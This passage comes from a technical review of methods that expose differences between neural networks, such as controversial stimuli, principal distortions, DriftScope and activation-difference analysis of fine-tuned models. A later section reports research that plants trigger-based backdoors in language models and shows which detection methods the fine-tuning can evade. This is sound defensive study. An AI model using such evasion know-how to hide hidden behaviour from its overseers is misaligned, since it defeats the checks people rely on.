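A test on ordinary photographs would be the most convincing confirmation. If metamers suggest that A is insensitive to ears and B relies on them, the researcher can cover the ears in photographs of animals, then cover an equally large area elsewhere as a control. Covering the ears should change B's responses more than covering the control area does, while A's responses should change about equally under both.

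## Optimising inputs so that networks disagree

Optimising an input to match an image's activations in network A reveals disagreements with network B only indirectly. We can search for them directly by including both networks in the objective. Nanda and colleagues did this by also pushing the input's activations in B away from those of the original image.

That objective still compares each network only with itself. To subtract one network's response from another's, a researcher needs a quantity that means the same thing in both. Units in separately trained networks don't correspond, so researchers have compared class scores, distances between images and sensitivity to small changes. If one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other, researchers can also compare their internal maps directly.

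### Controversial stimuli

Two accurate classifiers give most test photographs the same label, even if they rely on different features. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, illustrate this with pets and wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A classifier could separate the two by traces the camera leaves in the image and still appear to recognise animals in ordinary photographs.

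A controversial stimulus is an input that makes two or more models respond in clearly different ways. To make one, Golan and colleagues chose two classes, such as the digits 7 and 3. They then optimised an image so that model A detects a 7 and no 3, while model B detects a 3 and no 7. The score is the smallest of four numbers:

Controversiality = min {A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7)}

where A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains a 7. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.2 for a 3, and B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, so the score is 0.8. If B's probability for a 7 rose to 0.9, the score would drop to 0.1. Taking the minimum means that one model's confidence can't make up for the other's indecision.

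Golan and colleagues started the optimisation from noise, used no image prior and replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation. They required each image to score at least 0.75. A person's answer can't agree with both models, so every such image is evidence against at least one of them. An ordinary adversarial example doesn't guarantee this, because it may fool both models in the same way.

The first experiment compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of models, and 100 ordinary digits. For each image, they rated how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present, and they could give high ratings to several digits or to none. The second experiment compared seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. Sixty people each saw 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. A model's score was the correlation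 between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people.

Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to map images to labels. Controversial images for two discriminative digit classifiers usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently detected a different digit. Training one of the classifiers on pictures without digits did not prevent this.

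A generative model best predicted people's ratings of the digits. It has a separate network for each digit, which estimates how likely the image would be if it showed that digit. When the other model in the pair was discriminative, the controversial image almost always looked like the digit that the generative model had detected. For CIFAR-10, the best model was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are.

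Golan and colleagues checked two other explanations for the result on digits. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, did not match people any better than a single network. The generative model also kept its advantage when the optimisation started from real digits instead of noise.

These rankings depend on the mixture of images, and about 88 percent of the images in each experiment were controversial. On ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the generative one. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet did best. The hybrid did not significantly outperform the adversarially trained networks on the controversial images, so its overall lead over them came partly from the ordinary photographs. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the other people's average ratings did.

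The study used one trained copy of each model, so some disagreements may come from the random starting weights. The method is also hard to scale. Ten classes give 90 ordered class pairs for every pair of models, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 999,000, so a researcher would have to sample from them.

An older method, maximum differentiation competition, compares two models that each output a single number, such as an estimate of image quality. It changes an image to raise or lower one model's number while holding the other's fixed. A researcher could apply the same method to two perceptual losses by keeping an image at a fixed distance from a photograph in network A while increasing the distance in network B.

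### Choosing faces on which perceptual distances disagree

Distances between a network's representations of images retain more information than its class labels, which leave out most of what the network represents. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used such distances to compare six networks as models of how people judge the similarity of faces.

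All six had the VGG-16 architecture but different training:

- One learned to classify objects in photographs.
- Two learned to identify faces, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces.
- Two learned to compress and reconstruct faces, again one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces.
- One learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the settings of the 3D face model that produced an image.

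For each pair of faces, Golan and colleagues added up the squared differences between the two faces' activations in a layer. This sum is the feature loss without the division by the number of activations. This gave a separate perceptual distance for each network, and they optimised the faces to make the six distances disagree.

The distances have different scales, so the objective compares them by correlation. For example, three networks might give these distances for three pairs of faces:

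| Pair of faces | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 1 |

The correlation between A and B is 1, although B's distances are ten times larger. The correlation between A and C is −1. People's judgements of these faces could distinguish C from the other two networks, but not A from B.

The objective works as follows:

1. Treat one network as if it were the person being tested, and compute its distances for all the pairs.
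2. Correlate them with the distances from a second copy of the same network, trained from different starting weights.
3. Correlate them with the distances from each of the other five networks, and take the highest correlation.
4. Subtract this value from the correlation found in step 2. The result is the network's advantage.
5. Do the same for all six networks, combine the advantages, and adjust the faces by gradient ascent.

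Without the second copy, the optimisation could pick faces on which two networks differ only because of their random starting weights. The objective also uses whichever layer of each network correlates best, to avoid optimising for differences between neighbouring layers of the same network.

Before combining the advantages, Golan and colleagues transform each advantage x into −e^(−10x). Raising an advantage from −0.1 to 0 then improves the objective by about 1.72, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.2 improves it by only 0.23. The optimisation therefore concentrates on networks that the faces do not yet distinguish.

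Instead of changing the pixels directly, gradient ascent adjusted 398 settings of the 3D face model, 199 for shape and 199 for texture, and kept them within two standard deviations of the average face. This is a strong image prior, so the method can only find disagreements about plausible faces.

Golan and colleagues compared the optimised set with two others, each of 144 faces in 72 pairs. One had random faces, and the other had pairs chosen to cover a wide range of distances in the face model. Thirty people judged each set. In each trial, they arranged six pairs along a line from "identical" to "maximally different".

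| Set of faces | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | No network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others |
| Evenly spread distances | Same, although people agreed closely with one another |
| Controversial | The inverse-rendering network did significantly better than the other five |

On the evenly spread set, all six networks scored close to the maximum possible given how much people's judgements differed. A researcher who used only that set might have concluded that any of the six was a good model of human judgement. The inverse-rendering network again did best on a second controversial set, which was optimised from different starting faces.

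Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the winning network had an advantage because it had learned to recover the settings of the face model that generated the test images. Two other networks had also trained on faces from this model, so familiarity with synthetic faces can't fully explain the result, but only the winner had learned to estimate the settings that the optimisation adjusted. Testing the networks on faces from a different generator would be fairer.

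This study comes closest to using perceptual losses to separate networks, and it gives unusually direct evidence that optimisation helps. With the same networks and task, only the optimised faces singled out one network. However, Golan and colleagues used the faces to rank the networks rather than to find out what each one represents. To find that out, a researcher could take the pairs that one network places close together and another places far apart, and look for the property that separates them.

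### Principal distortions: sensitivity to small changes

Two networks may assign similar distances to pairs of photographs but respond differently to small changes in any one photograph. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) uses the Fisher information matrix to compare how networks respond to such changes.

Imagine an observer who sees a network's activations but not the image, with a little random noise added to each activation. The Fisher information matrix describes how well this observer could detect a tiny change to the image, for every possible pattern of pixel changes. If the noise is equally strong in every activation and its variance is 1, the matrix is

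I = JᵀJ

where J is the table of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. The network's sensitivity to a small change ε is √(εᵀIε).

For a tiny change to an image, the sensitivity equals the distance between the activations before and after the change. Its square is therefore the feature loss between the two images, up to a constant. So the Fisher matrix describes how a perceptual loss behaves very close to one image.

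The next table shows three small networks, each with two input pixels, p and q, and two activations. The notation diag(4, 1) means a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the sensitivity to p to the sensitivity to q.

| Network | Activations | Fisher matrix | Sensitivity to p | Sensitivity to q | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
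| A | 2p and q | diag(4, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | p and 2q | diag(1, 4) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | p and q | diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ratio of A's Fisher value to B's is 4 for a change in p and 1/4 for a change in q. Sensitivity is the square root of the Fisher value, so the sensitivity ratios are 2 and 1/2. A change that raises both pixels equally has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't distinguish the two networks. An earlier method by Zhou and colleagues compares two networks by finding the changes with the highest and lowest ratios. For A and B, these are the changes in p alone and in q alone.

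A ratio between two networks doesn't extend naturally to a third. Feather and colleagues therefore compare two distortions within each network, as in the last column, and choose the pair for which the log ratios vary most across all the networks. They call this pair the principal distortions. For A, B and C, the best pair is again p and q, whose log ratios (1, −1 and 0) have a variance of 2/3.

The comparison doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. If all of A's activations were ten times larger, its sensitivities would be 20 and 10, and its log ratio would still be 1.

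The method always produces two distortions, however many networks it compares. This helps in experiments with people, whose time is limited. Finding the most and least visible distortions separately for each of 16 networks would give 32 distortions to test. If each round of testing with two principal distortions eliminated half of the remaining networks, four rounds, or eight distortions, would be enough to leave one network.

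Feather and colleagues first tested four simple models of early human vision. The principal distortions clearly separated the models, whereas random distortions gave nearly the same log ratios for all four. The researchers then compared several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 using 100 photographs.

| Networks compared | What separated them | More sensitive to each distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet and ResNet-50 | Architecture | AlexNet to changes in textured or high-contrast regions, ResNet-50 to changes in smooth regions |
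| The same, plus versions trained on stylised photographs | Architecture | As above |
| The same standard networks, plus adversarially trained versions | Training | Most standard layers to unstructured noise, most robust layers to smooth colour changes and shading around edges |

The difference between the architectures also appeared in three new copies of each, trained from different starting weights. Feather and colleagues blurred either the foreground or the background to test whether the difference depended on the object or on fine detail. The distortion that affected AlexNet more always fell on the sharp part of the image, and the one that affected ResNet-50 more fell on the blurred part, so the difference depended on fine detail.

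The result for stylised photographs is surprising because training on them had greatly increased the ResNet-50's shape bias in the cue-conflict test. Feather and colleagues conclude that this training doesn't strongly affect local sensitivity. But their objective favours the largest differences, so it could miss an effect of training that is smaller than the effect of architecture. Comparing only the two versions of the ResNet-50 would test this directly.

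The mathematics is exact only for infinitely small changes, and a network may respond quite differently to changes large enough to see. Feather and colleagues had to enlarge the distortions by a factor of 20 to make them visible in print. They did not measure people's sensitivity to the distortions, although the method would suit such an experiment.

### DriftScope: comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy

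Fine-tuning starts from an existing network's weights, so each part of the new checkpoint has an obvious counterpart in the old one. *DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to compare text-to-image diffusion models before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning either taught the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, or removed an unwanted concept.

A diffusion model produces an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, cross-attention maps record how strongly each position in the image draws on each word of the prompt. DriftScope searches for words whose maps differ most between the two checkpoints:

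1. A language model fills the blank in a prompt such as "A photo of a ...". As in DEXTER, a set of adjustable numbers influences its choice.
2. Both checkpoints start generating an image from this prompt and the same noise. To save time, they run only the first four steps.
3. The objective adds up the absolute differences between the two checkpoints' cross-attention maps, then averages over several samples of noise.
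4. Backpropagation carries the derivatives through both frozen checkpoints to the adjustable numbers, which change to increase the difference.

Suppose one word's attention weights over two positions are 0.8 and 0.2 in the base model and 0.5 and 0.5 in the fine-tuned one. The absolute differences add up to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

This loss compares two networks on one prompt, unlike a standard perceptual loss, which compares two images in one network. Laria and colleagues also use LPIPS, but only to measure how much the resulting images differ.

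For each fine-tuned model, they ran the optimisation 500 times and kept the five most frequent words. They also reversed the objective to find words with little drift. Both checkpoints then generated 100 images for each word, using the same noise. The table gives the average CLIP similarity and LPIPS distance between paired images. Lower CLIP similarity or higher LPIPS distance means a greater change. ESD, SPM and Scissorhands remove a concept, and DreamBooth adds one.

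| Fine-tuning method and model | CLIP similarity, high-drift words | CLIP similarity, low-drift words | LPIPS, high-drift words | LPIPS, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| SPM, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Scissorhands, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
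| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DreamBooth, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but only SPM shows a clear gap in both measures. Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows almost no gap. A third condition with randomly chosen words would have shown whether the optimisation finds words that drift more than usual.

The words give a similar impression. When SPM removed the concept "church", the high-drift words were "church", "sermon", "house", "funeral" and "priest". When it removed "garbage", they included "truck" and "bus", which the person fine-tuning the model might not have thought to check. But after a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model learned a new car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" appeared among both the high-drift and low-drift words, so some of the lists may reflect which words the language model suggests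 most readily.

Laria and colleagues present separate evidence that fine-tuning causes unintended changes. They generated images for 10,000 prompts with several pairs of checkpoints and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how often visual concepts appeared. As a control, they compared two sets of images that the same model generated from different noise, and found only small differences. Most of the fine-tuned models differed from their base models much more.

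They also used each diffusion model's images as examples for classifying photographs. After SPM removed nudity from a model, its accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell by 18.9 points, although a standard measure of overall image quality hardly changed. These tests show that hidden damage occurs, but not whether DriftScope picks out the damaged concepts. Testing that would require comparing its word scores with the loss of accuracy for each class.

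The method is slow because it needs many runs, and it assumes that both checkpoints still work. Scissorhands damaged the model so badly that its images were poor for every word, and Laria and colleagues warn against relying on the word lists in such cases.

### Reading differences without optimising the input

If the activations of two checkpoints correspond, a researcher can also compare them on ordinary inputs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) passed 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through a language model and its fine-tuned copy. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences over the texts, separately for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

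They then translated the average difference into tokens. For a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, "Culinary" ranked near the top. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request also made it write about cakes.

Minder and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Given the activation differences and five test prompts, the agent identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. Without the differences, it did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

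They also tested whether the fine-tuned models used the difference. In three models, they replaced the part of each activation along the average difference with its value from the original model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning texts in all three models, but better on unrelated text in two. The difference therefore helped with the narrow task but tended to make predictions worse elsewhere, which suggests overfitting.

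The method depends on this overfitting. Mixing even a small amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, and once half the texts were unrelated, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad fine-tuning, such as training a model to chat, left little or no trace.

A hidden behaviour is harder to find when ordinary text doesn't activate it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a language model, so that a trigger in the prompt, such as a code word, switches on an unwanted behaviour. They then compared the fine-tuned and base models by their weights, activations and output probabilities.

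Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method on the basic backdoors. When the fine-tuning also discouraged changes on prompts without the trigger, comparisons of outputs and activations could fail. The best weight comparison still placed a word that revealed the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings, but some changes to the weights can hide a backdoor from it and not from the other methods.

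Optimising a prompt could in principle find a trigger that does not appear in ordinary text. None of these studies tested this, and it may be difficult. If a backdoor responds only to the complete trigger, prompts that contain part of it may produce no gradient to follow. Optimising the input helps most when the disagreement grows gradually as the input changes, as it did with the faces.

### When a large difference is an important one

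Klabunde and colleagues explain that two networks can have very similar outputs even when their activations are dissimilar. If their outputs differ, however, their activations must also differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the network's output is the first. A researcher compares the base and fine-tuned versions of the network on two inputs.

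| Input | Base activations | Fine-tuned activations | Squared difference | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

An objective that maximises the difference in activations would choose the first input, although only the second reveals a change in behaviour.

Differences of scale can distort the optimisation in another way. Suppose fine-tuning makes every activation in a layer 10 percent larger, and the weights that follow shrink to compensate. The squared difference between the checkpoints is 0.05 for an input with activations of (1, 2) and 5 for one with activations of (10, 20). Gradient ascent would then find whatever activates the layer most strongly, which would appear to be the main effect of fine-tuning. The normalised distance used for model metamers would be 0.1 for both inputs, so the optimisation would favour neither.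 The correlations in the face study and the log ratios in principal distortions handle overall scale similarly.

Comparisons of weights are not exempt. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, merely reordering a layer's units makes the difference between the weights large.

The replacement test that Minder and colleagues used would also work for image networks. After finding an input with a large difference, a researcher could replace the differing part of the fine-tuned network's activations with the base network's values and measure how the output changes. The replacement would have no effect for the first input in the table and would restore the original output for the second.

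A difference can also affect the output without being the one the researcher is looking for. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results had looked like detections when they compared the backdoored model only with its base. The controls gave similar results, so the comparisons had picked up the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. Similarly, a classifier fine-tuned on medical scans needs a control fine-tuned on the same scans without the change under study.

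A separate problem is that two classifiers may strongly disagree about an unnatural input, such as an image that looks like noise. This is a real difference between them, but it may never affect how they classify photographs.

Searching natural images for a disagreement can help show whether it matters in practice. Golan and colleagues point out that their score can be used to search a large collection as well as to generate images. If no photograph in the collection produces nearly as much disagreement as the optimised image, disagreement that strong is probably rare in ordinary use. A backdoor would still be a concern, because someone who knows the trigger can supply the rare input on purpose.
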